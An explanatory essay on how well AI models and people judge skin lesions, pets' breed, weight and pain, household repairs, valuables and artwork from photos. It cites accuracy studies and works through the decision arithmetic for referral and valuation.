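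SkinVision users may get a dermatologist's review as well as the software's assessment. In the study reported in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, dermatologists checked every photo and could correct the app's assessment within 48 hours.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three products that charge $5 to $10 a week. They used 102 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Half showed cancers, and the images came equally from people with light, medium and dark skin. On average, the four products named the right condition 22% of the time. They missed 62.5% of the melanomas. ChatGPT did best on cancer, detecting 58.8% of cases and correctly ruling it out in 80.4% of the other images. The worst app, Rash Detector, detected only a third of the cancers.

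Correct diagnoses fell from 25.0% on the lightest skin to 18.4% on the darkest. Cancer detection was best on medium skin, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Having 34 images in each group is too few to measure the gap well, but earlier tests of other skin software also found worse results on dark skin.

Doctors had considered every one of these lesions worth a biopsy, so the test contained few easy cases. Easier tests can overstate accuracy instead. Shah and Agarwal describe a study in which ChatGPT scored 81.2%, but the study included ten images of melanoma and none of ordinary moles. ChatGPT therefore never had to tell the two apart, which is what most people with a worrying mole need it to do.

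### Photos with a doctor's note

Jiang and colleagues used 5,811 consultations from a Yale hospital service, with 46,405 images taken between 2014 and 2023. In these consultations, a hospital doctor asks a dermatologist for an opinion, typically with a short note. The dermatologists' diagnoses were the reference standard. About 44% of the cases were severe, compared with less than 20% in the public image collections that researchers normally use.

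GPT-4.1's top three diagnoses from these images alone included the correct one about 25% of the time, compared with 32.35% to 48.60% on the public collections. Hospital inpatients have more drug reactions and other complicated rashes than people at home do, so accuracy on an ordinary patch of eczema is probably higher than 25%.

Some of the rise to about 39% with the notes could have come from the doctors' own guesses, so the researchers separated notes that suggested a diagnosis from notes that only described the case.

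| Type of note | Right from images alone | Right with the note | Right answers that the note turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the case only | 23.54% | 32.24% | 32.8% |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 23.11% | 46.61% | 23.0% |

GPT-4.1 started from almost the same accuracy in both groups, so the photos were probably about equally hard to read. The extra 14 points with suggestive notes therefore seem to come largely from the suggestions, which helped because the referring doctors were often right.

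The last column covers only cases that GPT-4.1 had got right from the images. When it was also given a note, even one that didn't suggest a diagnosis, it got about a third of those cases wrong. Some of this may be ordinary variation between attempts, but the weaker models lost a much larger share of their right answers. When the note suggested a diagnosis, LLaVA-Med, a freely downloadable medical model, got 70.7% of the few cases it had previously got right wrong. A patient's description would usually be less informed than a doctor's note, so it might help less and mislead more.

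A wrong diagnosis matters less if it still indicates that the condition is serious. From images alone, the diagnoses GPT-4.1 listed pointed to a serious condition in only 36.4% of the serious cases. With notes, that figure rose to between 55% and 65%. The researchers graded how serious the listed diagnoses were, but did not ask whether the patient needed urgent care, which a model might answer better.

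The dermatologists who traced most of the downloadable models' failures to visual features also scored the answers. When MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, was given only images, its correct answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 for specific visual detail and its wrong ones averaged 1.23. The gap in factual accuracy was smaller, with averages of 4.50 for correct answers and 3.36 for wrong ones. The wrong answers tended to combine reasonable medical statements with vague descriptions of the skin. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone would not fix such errors.

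This is convincing for small models, but a description can also be vague because the photo shows little. The dermatologists did not review GPT-4.1's answers, and stronger models have appeared since. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) report in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed nearly as well as a single dermatologist on photos that patients took themselves.

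### Models against doctors of differing experience

How a model compares with doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) had 652 physicians sort lesions into nine diagnostic categories. Each physician judged 100 cases from a pool of 1,117 that deliberately included rare and atypical ones. The researchers gave the same kind of task to an older image classifier and two versions of PanDerm, a model trained on skin images.

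Physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience were right 59.1% of the time, and those with more than ten years were right 74.2% of the time. The better version of PanDerm scored 72.2%, about the same as physicians with three to ten years' experience. The older classifier scored 56.7%, below the beginners. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the better version of PanDerm worked from dermatoscope images. Its score therefore does not apply to an assistant looking at a phone photo.

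PanDerm seemed to beat the physicians on the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. But it correctly identified 94% of harmless lesions (its specificity), so its sensitivity must have been about 70%, meaning it missed roughly three in ten cancers. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity.

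McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, says the physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. That was probably deliberate, since a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy, but balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally. The averages also suggest that caution alone did not help much, since a specificity of 65% and a balanced accuracy of 0.65 imply that the physicians as a whole caught only about 65% of the cancers.

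Adding ordinary photos and patient information lowered PanDerm's accuracy from 72.2% to 66.3%. The researchers think the test photos were taken from further away than the close-ups in PanDerm's training material. GPT-4.1 had improved with extra information in the Yale consultations, so whether context helps seems to depend on the model and the form of the context. Many of the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed were on palms and soles, perhaps because public image collections contain few melanomas from those places. Most of the patients were of European origin, so the study provides little evidence about darker skin.

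### When to send someone to a doctor

Someone with a worrying mole doesn't need to know its exact name to decide whether to have it examined. Let p be the probability that the mole is cancer, c the harm from an unneeded visit and m the harm from a missed cancer. Harm here includes worry, lost time and money spent, as well as damage to health.

If the person goes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the visit is unneeded only when the mole is harmless. If the person stays at home, the expected cost is p × m. Going is better when

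(1 − p) × c < p × m,

which is the same as

p > c ÷ (c + m).

If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad as an unneeded visit (m = 200c), the threshold is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. A mole that is 98% likely to be harmless has a 2% chance of being cancer, which is four times the threshold. The expected harm is 0.98c from going to a doctor and 4c from staying at home, so a doctor should see the mole.

The 200 is only an illustration, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At a 2% risk, seeing a doctor is better as long as a missed cancer is more than 49 times as bad as an unneeded visit, which seems safe to assume for melanoma. Freeman and colleagues cite five-year survival of up to 91% to 95% when doctors find it early, and Willem, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, describe how the risk of recurrence rises with the tumour's thickness. Slow-growing carcinomas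 are usually less dangerous, so a short delay does less harm.

The threshold doesn't mean that everyone should see a doctor about every mole. Jahn and colleagues confirmed six melanomas among 1,204 lesions, or about 0.5%. Their patients were at high risk, so the rate for an average mole on an average person must be well below that. However, people don't usually photograph an average mole. At a Dutch skin cancer day included in Freeman and colleagues' review, visitors picked out the spots they wanted checked. Experts judged nine of the 109 spots that the app could assess, or 8.3%, to be malignant or precancerous. People who attend such a day may be at higher risk than most, but the base rate for a mole someone chooses to ask about could easily be above 0.5%.

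The same reasoning shows how accurate an answer must be before someone can safely rely on it to skip seeing a doctor. If 10,000 moles each have a 2% chance of being cancer, about 200 are cancers. At the accuracy Shah and Agarwal measured, ChatGPT would call about 82 of those harmless, along with about 7,880 of the moles that really are harmless. A mole it calls harmless therefore still has about a 1% chance of being cancer, twice the threshold. The table repeats the calculation with the sensitivity and specificity of other judges.

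| Who judges the photo | Chance of cancer before | After a clear answer | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists working remotely | 2% | 0.15% | 9.6% |
| SkinVision, from the 2020 review | 2% | 0.52% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 2% | 1.03% | 5.8% |
| Rash Detector | 2% | 1.62% | 3.7% |

Only the dermatologists bring the risk comfortably below 0.5%. PanDerm would leave it at about 0.65%, despite its high balanced accuracy, because it misses too many cancers. The rows are not a fair ranking, because they come from tests on different lesions and some of the dermatologists had dermatoscope images. A newer assistant might do much better than GPT-4o, but to bring a 2% risk down to 0.5% with a specificity of 80%, it would need a sensitivity of at least 80% on photos like the ones people send.

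The formula also leaves some things out. A doctor can miss a cancer too, which makes a visit less valuable. Someone who stays at home may go later if the mole changes, which makes a first miss less harmful. Appointments are also limited, so at the threshold, where doctors see 200 harmless moles for every cancer, some of those visits may delay a person at higher risk.

Rashes should be judged differently from moles, because most are not cancer and the question is often how soon to get help. A mild itchy patch can usually wait a few days. A rash with fever, widespread blistering, sores in the mouth or eyes, or purple spots that don't fade when pressed needs urgent care, whatever the cause. A photo cannot show a fever, so an assistant that has only the picture can miss the most important fact.

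### False reassurance and needless alarm

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on what the person would have done without it. Someone who was about to book an appointment may decide not to if an assistant calls the mole harmless. Freeman and colleagues considered such delay the main danger of skin apps. Someone who would never have seen a doctor loses much less from the same mistake, and a correct warning could save their life. An assistant rarely knows which situation a person is in, but if they mention an appointment, it should tell them to keep it.

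Needless alarm is far more common. If the patients in Jahn and colleagues' study had acted on every warning from SkinVision, they would have had 224 lesions checked, compared with the dermatologists' nine. Each check takes time and can lead to a biopsy and a scar. Willem and colleagues report that false alarms from follow-up scans for melanoma can cause anxiety that lasts well after the matter is settled. People may also learn to ignore frequent warnings. An assistant that recommended a doctor for every mole would never miss a cancer, but its advice would not depend on what the photo showed.

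The asymmetry between c and m still favours caution for any mole that is new, changing, bleeding or unlike the person's others, but it doesn't justify frightening language. At a 2% risk, an assistant can recommend a visit to a doctor and also say that the mole is probably harmless.

### Whether to name a likely diagnosis

An assistant could leave out diagnoses and say only whether and how soon to see a doctor. The case for this is strongest when a diagnosis would reassure the person. One of Shah and Agarwal's images showed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on dark skin. ChatGPT and two of the apps called it post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation, a harmless dark patch that remains after irritated skin heals. The third app called it a bruise. A person who got the same harmless diagnosis from three products would have had little reason to see a doctor, even if each had also recommended it.

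Models may also give a diagnosis that depends little on the photo. When researchers covered the lesion in 200 images, MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, according to *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026).

However, naming a condition helps people look it up, ask a pharmacist a sensible question and understand why an assistant recommends seeing a doctor. Many skin problems are minor, and someone with athlete's foot needs treatment more than a general warning about the limits of photos. Refusing to name anything could also lead people to use apps that identify conditions badly.

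An assistant can avoid some errors by giving a short list of possible diagnoses instead of just one. In *Reliability and Accuracy of Inpatient Teledermatology in Asian Patients*, remote and in-person dermatologists agreed on the specific diagnosis in 67.4% of cases, but their lists of possible diagnoses agreed in 97.4%. GPT-4.1's top three included the right diagnosis far less often in the Yale consultations, so an assistant's list deserves less trust than a dermatologist's.

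An assistant should probably name likely diagnoses when confusing them would not change how soon the person should see a doctor. If one possibility is melanoma, it should recommend an examination before mentioning harmless explanations, so that the person doesn't take those as a reason to wait. For a rash, differences in treatment may matter more than urgency. Eczema and ringworm can both appear as an itchy, scaly patch, but a steroid cream that calms eczema can help ringworm spread. If the assistant can't tell them apart from the photo, it should name both and suggest a skin scraping before the person starts using a steroid.

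## Pets, household repairs and valuables

An itchy, scaly patch is harder to judge from a photo on a dog than on a person, because the dog can't say how long it has itched or whether it hurts, and fur hides most of its skin. Photos of household repairs and valuables can also leave out important information, since whether a socket is safe or a violin is valuable usually depends on what is behind the surface or on the object's history.

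Appearance is a much better guide to some questions than to others. Trained people can judge a cat's weight quite well from photos, but people often get a mixed-breed dog's breed wrong even in person.

### Breed

Animal shelters commonly label dogs by breed from their looks, and a DNA test can check the label. *Comparison of Adoption Agency Breed Identification and DNA Breed Identification of Dogs* (Voith, Ingram and colleagues, 2009) reports DNA tests on 20 dogs adopted from 17 places. The agencies had named specific breeds for 16 of them. The tests confirmed a named breed as one of the main ones in only four of these dogs, and in 14 they did not detect at least one of the breeds the agency had named.

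Even the four matches are weak. In three of them, the matching breed made up at most 12.5% of the dog's ancestry, about one great-grandparent's share, according to the National Canine Research Council's summary of the study. The owners had also volunteered their dogs, and those who doubted a label may have been more eager to test it.

A larger comparison, *A canine identity crisis* (2018), gave better results. Shelter staff named the main breed correctly for 56.7% of 384 dogs, and at least one breed correctly for 67.7%, though the DNA analysis listed up to eight breeds per dog, which gave them more chances of a match. They named both main breeds correctly for only 10.4% of the dogs, and more than half of those were purebred.

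Mistakes matter most for pit bull-type dogs, which some governments restrict. Olson, Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff*, compared staff labels with DNA tests for 120 dogs. The tests identified 25 as pit bull types, while the staff collectively labelled 62 that way. Individual assessors recognised between 33% and 75% of the pit bull types and correctly ruled out between 52% and 100% of the other dogs. Veterinarians did no better than anyone else, according to Maddie's Fund (2016), an American animal charity.

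These assessors saw the dogs in person, so a sharper photo would not have helped them. A few genes control much of a dog's size, coat and ear shape, so a dog can look like one ancestor but inherit most of its other genes from the rest. A model might detect patterns that people miss, but it cannot identify ancestry from a photo if that ancestry doesn't affect the dog's appearance.

DNA tests have weaknesses too. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, sent samples from 21 dogs to two companies, which sometimes returned different breeds for the same dog. Most of the disagreement came from the difficulty of distinguishing the American Pit Bull Terrier from the closely related American Staffordshire Terrier. The shelter labels often made a larger error, putting a dog in the wrong group altogether.

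An assistant can reasonably name the breed of a typical purebred. For a mixed-breed dog, it should say which breeds the dog resembles and add that its ancestry may be quite different. It should be especially reluctant to call a dog a pit bull, because a landlord or an insurer might act on the label.

### Weight

Vets use a body condition score, usually on a nine-point scale, to judge whether an animal is too fat or too thin. For cats, 1 to 3 is too thin, 4 or 5 is ideal, 6 or 7 is overweight, and 8 or 9 is obese. The vet looks for a waist from above and checks the line of the belly from the side, then feels for the ribs, spine and hips, because a thick coat can hide both fat and bones. If the animal is a healthy weight, the vet can easily feel the ribs under a thin layer of fat.

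Graff, Lea and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-evaluator bias and applicability of feline body condition score from visual assessment*, measured how much accuracy evaluators lose when they can't touch the cat. One evaluator scored 38 cats by hand. Nine evaluators, five of them clinicians and four of them veterinary students, later scored the same cats from one photo taken above and one taken from the side. The photo scores differed from the hands-on scores by an average of 0.61 points. The evaluators confused ideal with overweight for 15.5% of cats, but confused ideal with obese less than 2% of the time. The students, after an hour of training, did about as well as the clinicians.

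Two decent photos are nearly enough to judge a cat's body condition. However, the study included no underweight cats and only two with long hair, so it provides little evidence about thin cats or those whose coats hide the most. Pose can also affect the score. One black cat weighing 9.2 kilograms scored 9 when examined by hand, but evaluators most often gave it a 7 when its body was bent in the photo. A second pair of photos, with a clearer side view, raised their most common score to 8.

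Owners are much worse at judging their own animals. *What do Brazilian owners know about canine obesity* compared 926 owners' assessments with those of vets. It found that 13% of owners of ideal-weight dogs thought their dog was thinner than it was, as did 55% of owners of overweight dogs and 68% of owners of obese dogs. In *Dog Owners' Perceptions of Canine Body Composition* (2023), owners underestimated their dog's body condition in 35% of assessments and overestimated it in 5%.

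Showing owners a chart doesn't seem to fix this. In *Owner misperception of canine body condition persists*, Eastland-Jones, German and colleagues (2014) asked 110 British dog owners to score their dogs first without a chart and then with one. Most owners (77%) believed the chart had helped, but the owners' scores still agreed only weakly with the investigator's. Some owners may also have a different idea of what a healthy dog looks like. In a New Zealand survey, *Potential Owner-Related Risk Factors That May Contribute to Obesity in Companion Dogs*, about one in five respondents did not agree that a dog's ribs, hips and spine should be easy to feel but not visible.

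An owner's remark that a dog is "just big-boned" is weak evidence and should not outweigh a clear photo. The assistant can ask the owner to run flat fingers along the dog's ribs and compare the feeling with their own hand. Healthy ribs feel roughly like the back of a flat hand. If they feel more like the palm, the dog is probably carrying too much fat, and if they feel like the knuckles of a fist, it is probably too thin.

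### Pain

Cats show pain in subtle ways, and vets prescribe them fewer painkillers than dogs. Evangelista, Watanabe and colleagues (2019), in *Facial expressions of pain in cats*, developed the Feline Grimace Scale, which turns a picture of a cat's face into a number. The scorer checks five signs:

- **Ears:** the tips move apart and rotate outwards.
- **Eyes:** the lids narrow until the opening is less than half as high as it is wide.
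- **Muzzle:** it tenses from a round shape into a flatter oval.
- **Whiskers:** they point forward and stand on end.
- **Head:** it drops below the shoulders, or the chin tilts towards the chest.

Each sign scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is moderate or the scorer is unsure, and 2 if it is obvious. The scorer adds the points and divides by the highest total possible, leaving out any sign that the picture doesn't show. Suppose a cat has slightly rotated ears (1), squinting eyes (2), a slightly tense muzzle (1) and a normal head position (0), and its whiskers are invisible against a pale wall. The score is 4 out of 8, or 0.5. Evangelista and colleagues recommend considering pain relief for scores above 0.39.

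The test of the scale used 110 images of 55 cats, 35 of them hospital patients and 20 healthy. In 43 of the images, the cat was in pain according to the reference standard, an established pain scale that includes touching the sore area. A cut-off of 0.39 on the tested scale correctly identified 39 of those 43 as showing pain (90.7% sensitivity) and 58 of the other 67 as not showing pain (86.6% specificity).

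These figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same images, and they based it on scores from an observer who had also examined the cats and picked the images. However, four experienced scorers who did not know which cats were ill gave very similar scores on average.

The pictures were also better than most owners' photos. A camera filmed each cat undisturbed in its cage for six minutes, and the observer picked a clear frame in which the cat faced the camera and was not sleeping, grooming or miaowing. Two black cats were left out because their features didn't show clearly enough. An owner who photographs a dozing cat could easily mistake sleepy eyes for a sign of pain, so several pictures of the cat awake and undisturbed are better than one.

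Owners can use the scale without veterinary training. In *Agreement and reliability of the Feline Grimace Scale*, Evangelista and Steagall (2021) had five owners, five nurses, five students and five vets score 100 images, and the first three groups all agreed well with the vets. Scores for the muzzle and whiskers were the least consistent. *Understanding the Feline Grimace Scale* (2025) found that the same two signs were the worst at distinguishing cats in pain from cats that weren't, so a scorer should put more trust in the ears, eyes and head.

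The Feline Grimace Scale may miss some pain in flat-faced breeds. In *Agreement, reliability and responsiveness of the Feline Grimace Scale* (2025), a study of 28 such cats, scores from images averaged 0.08 lower than scores given in the room. For an individual cat, the gap could reach about 0.37, nearly as much as the score of 0.39 at which pain relief is recommended.

Software has so far been less accurate than trained people. In *Automated landmark-based cat facial analysis and its applications* (2024), a program judged pain from the positions of 48 points on a cat's face. It was right 73% of the time when people marked the points and 66% when software found them, so some of its errors came from misplaced points. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* (2026), a review, gives accuracies of about 77% for programs that use facial points and 65% for classifiers that learn directly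 from the whole picture.

For *Can generative AI detect pain in calves?*, Michigan State University researchers filmed six calves before and after a worker burned off their horn buds. They gave 250 still images and a three-page guide to one trained person and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary AI assistant from 2025. Claude's ratings agreed well with the person's on whether a calf was asleep, moderately well on drooping ears and tension above the eyes, and poorly on dilated nostrils and ears pointing backwards.

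The result for the ears shows a limit of the model. The person had scored every image twice and was very consistent about ears pointing backwards, so the sign must have been visible. The person was only moderately consistent about tension above the eyes, so the images may be ambiguous about that sign, and a better model might not do much better on it.

A cat with a low score on the Feline Grimace Scale may still be unwell. Evangelista and colleagues designed the scale for acute pain, not chronic pain such as arthritis, and some emergencies don't show in the face. A male cat that strains in the litter tray but passes no urine needs a vet at once, because he may have a blocked urethra, which can kill him within days. An assistant that suspects pain should also warn the owner not to give human painkillers, since a single tablet of paracetamol (sold as Tylenol in the United States) can kill a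 cat.

### Lumps and skin disease

Many lumps on dogs are harmless, including the common lipoma, a soft ball of fat under the skin. But a mast cell tumour, which can spread and kill, sometimes looks and feels the same. A vet can tell them apart by drawing out some cells with a thin needle and examining them under a microscope, where fat cells and mast cells look very different. The procedure is quick and most dogs don't need an anaesthetic, so a new or growing lump is worth showing to a vet for the same reason that a probably harmless mole is worth showing to a doctor.

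Naming the exact type of tumour and grading how dangerous it is usually requires more than a needle sample. It takes a piece of tissue, which shows how the cells are arranged (Di Napoli, Zumbo and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Veterinary Pathology*).

Di Napoli and colleagues also tested a model based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 51 skin tumours from dogs. The model received photos of each tumour, then microscope images of the cells and finally images of the tissue. A pathologist had chosen the most informative microscope fields. With all the images, the model named the tumour correctly in 34 cases (66.7%), got only the broad type right in 12 and was wrong in five. Some of the errors would have mattered to an owner, because the model repeatedly mistook melanocytoma, which is benign, for melanoma and confused mast cell tumours with histiocytomas, which usually disappear without treatment.

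An owner's photo contains only the first and least informative part of that evidence, so a diagnosis from it deserves less trust than these results suggest. The study also included only tumours, so it didn't test whether the model could tell a tumour from an abscess, a cyst or a swollen insect bite, which is what many owners are looking at.

*VetClaw* (Hasan, AlSobeh and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, on skin disease in pets, using two public photo collections. The models had to pick the disease from a list, given the photo alone, a description of the symptoms alone, or both.

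| Photos | Model | Photo only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog skin disease, 4 classes | Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.3% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| Dog skin disease, 4 classes | InternVL3-38B | 31.9% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Pet diseases, 22 classes | Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Pet diseases, 22 classes | InternVL3-38B | 52.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Hasan and colleagues conclude that photos work best together with symptoms. That is sensible advice, but the table is poor evidence for it. A model that scores 100% without seeing the animal has probably received a description that gives the answer away, a risk the researchers mention, and real owners don't write textbook descriptions. In two of the four rows, adding the photo made the answers worse.

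The photo-only column is more useful. With four dog skin diseases to choose from, the models were right about a third of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They did better with 22 classes, probably because that collection includes problems that look quite different, such as dental disease in cats. Both models are much weaker than the best assistants of late 2026, so the low scores don't show how much a photo of a dog's skin can reveal.

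### Questions from pet owners

The most realistic test of veterinary photos is *PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), which resembles MIRAGE, the collection of gardeners' questions. Its questions about dogs and cats come from a Korean website where verified vets reply to the public. The test set has 2,000 questions with a photo and 2,000 without. About 85% of the photo questions ask for a diagnosis.

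Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the vet's, fact by fact. GPT-4.1 scored 0.569 out of 1 on questions without photos and 0.531 on questions with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.550 to 0.524, and the nine other models that accept images also did worse on questions with photos. But the two sets contain different questions, and owners may be more likely to send a photo when a problem is hard to describe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that harder questions, the models' weaker handling of images, or both could explain the drop.

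The answers seemed much better than they were. A second AI judge, which rated them for relevance and information without seeing the vet's reply, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.81 out of 5 on the photo questions. Like that judge, an owner can easily recognise a full, relevant answer but can't tell how much of it a vet would agree with.

The vets' replies are not a strong reference standard, because the vets had not examined the animals. A veterinary expert checked 100 of the question-and-answer pairs and found 85 of the answers correct. The researchers had also removed replies that were speculative or only told the owner to visit a clinic, so PetQA, like the plant tests, can't show how often a photo is not enough.

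### Repairs

Many car insurers let drivers send photos of damage instead of bringing in the car. An estimator, sometimes using software, prices the damage visible in them. When repair shops then take the car apart, they routinely find more damage and ask the insurer for a further payment, called a supplement.

The outer cover of a modern car bumper is flexible plastic, which can spring back into shape after a knock. Behind it are a foam block and a steel bar that absorb the impact by crushing and bending, and often sensors for parking or automatic braking. A photo may show only a few scratches when the bar is bent and the radar points the wrong way. This hidden damage can raise the repair bill, and a damaged bar gives less protection in the next crash.

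Household repairs can hide faults in the same way, and for most of them there is a test that finds what the eye can't.

| Repair | What a photo can establish | What it may not show | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bumper after a knock | Scratches, gaps, missing parts | Crushed foam, a bent bar, a misaligned sensor | Remove the cover, measure the body and read the car's fault codes |
| Crack in a wall | Its direction and, with a ruler in the picture, its width | Whether it is still growing, and why | Measure it at the same points for several months, then check the drains and foundations if it grows |
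| New electrical socket | Scorch marks, broken plastic, misplaced wires if the cover is off | A loose connection or a break in the earth wire | An electrician's tests with a meter |
| Weld on a trailer | Surface holes, visible cracks, an uneven seam | Metal that never fused below the surface | Ultrasound or X-ray |

The socket is the most misleading of these because it can look right and work for years with a broken earth wire. The earth wire does nothing in normal use and matters only when a fault makes the metal case of an appliance live. A sound earth then lets a large current flow, which cuts off the supply. If the wire is broken, the case stays live, and the safety of anyone who touches it depends on whether the house has a device that detects leaking current.

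A photo can show that a repair is bad much more easily than it can show that it is good. One scorch mark is enough to judge a socket unsafe, but judging it safe requires ruling out every dangerous fault, including those out of sight. Suppose 10% of home-wired sockets have a dangerous fault, 40% of those faults are visible in a photo, and an observer spots every visible fault without raising false alarms. Of 1,000 sockets, 100 are dangerous, and 60 of those look fine, as do the 900 safe ones. A socket that looks fine still has a 60 in 960 chance of being dangerous, or about 6%.

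These numbers are only illustrative, but they help separate the model's limits from the photo's. A model that noticed just half of the visible faults would leave the risk at about 8%. A perfect model would lower it to 6%, and only a meter could lower it much further. Current models may also struggle to trace wires through a crowded box, because the models in *Humanity's First Exam* often made mistakes about position or the path of a line.

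Telling someone that a socket in a photo "looks fine" is risky because they will probably take it to mean the socket is safe. An assistant can say instead that it sees no scorching or damaged insulation, that a photo can't show whether the earth is connected, and that an electrician should test the socket before anyone uses it. This much caution is unnecessary for a shelf bracket that holds paperbacks, but it makes sense for brakes, gas pipes, ladders, balconies and anything else that could injure someone if it failed.

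### Valuables

An owner who photographs an old violin may find a label inside that reads "Stradivarius". Factories put such labels in huge numbers of cheap instruments to show which model they had copied. A genuine Stradivarius can be worth millions of dollars and a factory copy a few hundred. Copies far outnumber genuine violins, so the label is almost no evidence that Stradivari made the instrument. An expert would examine the wood, varnish and carving in person, and could have a specialist date the growth rings in the front, which would rule out Stradivari if the tree was still growing after he died in 1737.

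Authorship can multiply an object's price even when the object stays almost the same. In 2005, two dealers paid $1,175 for a damaged and heavily overpainted *Salvator Mundi*, sold as a copy after Leonardo da Vinci. A photo taken then would have shown mainly the overpainting. After restorers cleaned the painting and several scholars attributed it to Leonardo himself, it sold for $450 million in 2017, though other experts still dispute the attribution.

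Condition has a smaller but still large effect on price. Collectors pay much less for a polished coin, a watch with a repainted dial or a vase with a repaired crack. Good repairs are meant to be invisible, so photos often don't show them. Restored areas on pottery or a painting may glow differently from the rest under an ultraviolet lamp.

Professional standards allow appraisers to work from photos if they disclose it. In the United States, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice require appraisers to sign a statement of whether they personally inspected the object. If the valuation relies on something uncertain, such as the owner's word that a painting is genuine, the appraiser must state this as an "extraordinary assumption" and warn that it may have affected the result. An appraiser who can neither get the necessary information nor make a credible assumption must turn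 down the job.

An assistant can follow the same practice by giving a separate price for each possibility. Suppose a drawing has a 5% chance of being an original worth $10,000 and a 95% chance of being a print worth $200. The average is 0.05 × $10,000 + 0.95 × $200 = $690, but the drawing is not worth $690 in either case. An owner who relied on that figure would ask far too much for a print or far too little for an original.

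The owner can also use the two prices to decide whether to pay for an expert's opinion. If the owner would otherwise sell the drawing for $200, a reliable examination has a 5% chance of gaining them $9,800, so it is worth up to $490. If the chance of an original were 0.1%, the examination would be worth less than $10, and the owner could sell the print without one. The assistant should base both prices on recent sales of similar objects rather than on asking prices, because overpriced objects can stay listed online for years without selling.

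## Judging artwork and handmade things

Recent sales can show what a drawing is worth, but no sale or laboratory test can settle how good it is. The closest thing to a reference standard is agreement among people who know the field. Creativity researchers often use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experienced judges score a set of works independently, using their own expertise instead of fixed criteria. If their scores agree closely, the researchers treat the average as the right answer.

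In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts score written critiques of artworks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.54 on how much a critique covered and how well it was written, but only 0.35 on depth, accuracy and fit with the artwork's culture. A model can't match both experts when they disagree, so low agreement also limits what a test of a model can show.

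### Checkable faults, aims and taste

Suppose someone knits a loose, mustard-yellow jumper with one sleeve two centimetres longer than the other. A tape measure can confirm the difference. The loose fit is a fault only if the knitter wanted a close one, and whether mustard is a nice colour is a matter of taste. Most works raise questions of measurement, intention and taste.

| Work | Can be checked | Depends on the maker's aim | Taste |
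|---|---|---|---|
| Painting of a street | Do the kerbs and roof lines meet at one point? | Should the street look realistic? | Busy or empty scenes |
| Portrait | Do the eyes line up with the rest of the face? | Should it be a likeness? | Smooth or heavy brushwork |
| Photograph | Have the bright areas lost all detail? | Should the person be a silhouette? | Colour or black and white |
| Sewn or knitted garment | Is the seam even? | Should it fit closely? | Mustard or navy |

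Perspective can be checked exactly. In a picture drawn in linear perspective, the kerbs and roof lines of a straight, level street all point to a single vanishing point. *ControlVP* (2025), a method for correcting AI-generated street scenes, uses software to find these points and measure how many degrees off they are. A painter can easily do much the same with a ruler to check an assistant's complaint about perspective.

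Many painters bend perspective on purpose, so a crooked street isn't necessarily a mistake. If the painter hasn't explained the aim, an assistant can state its assumption, for example "if you wanted the street to look realistic, the roof on the left is too steep". Beginners may especially need this help, since the novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) often struggled to find their own errors and lacked feedback that matched their intentions.

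Models seem to judge aesthetics less well than accuracy. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) compares models' ratings of charts with experts' ratings. Models did relatively well at judging whether a chart represented its data faithfully and worst at judging aesthetics, where their correlations with the experts on three aspects were only 0.18 to 0.41 (1 would be a perfect match). The difference is less clear from the size of their errors. On a five-point scale, models were off by about 0.76 points on aesthetics, while even the best model was off by 0.83 on fidelity to the data.

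### What the photo changes

A photo can make a painting look as if it has faults that it doesn't. If the camera isn't square to the canvas, the canvas looks lopsided and upright lines lean, so an assistant may mistake the effect of the camera angle for the painter's error. Glare on varnish hides dark areas. Light from the front makes thick paint look flatter, while light from the side exaggerates its texture. A sheet of white paper beside the canvas helps the assistant allow for the colour of the lighting.

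A photo of a jumper laid flat shows its stitches and seams but not how it hangs. A photo of someone wearing it shows the fit, but only on that person and in that pose. Neither photo shows whether the wool is soft or scratchy, how heavy the jumper is or whether the cuffs spring back after stretching. Shrinking the photo can also turn fine, regular stitches into ripples that aren't in the knitting.

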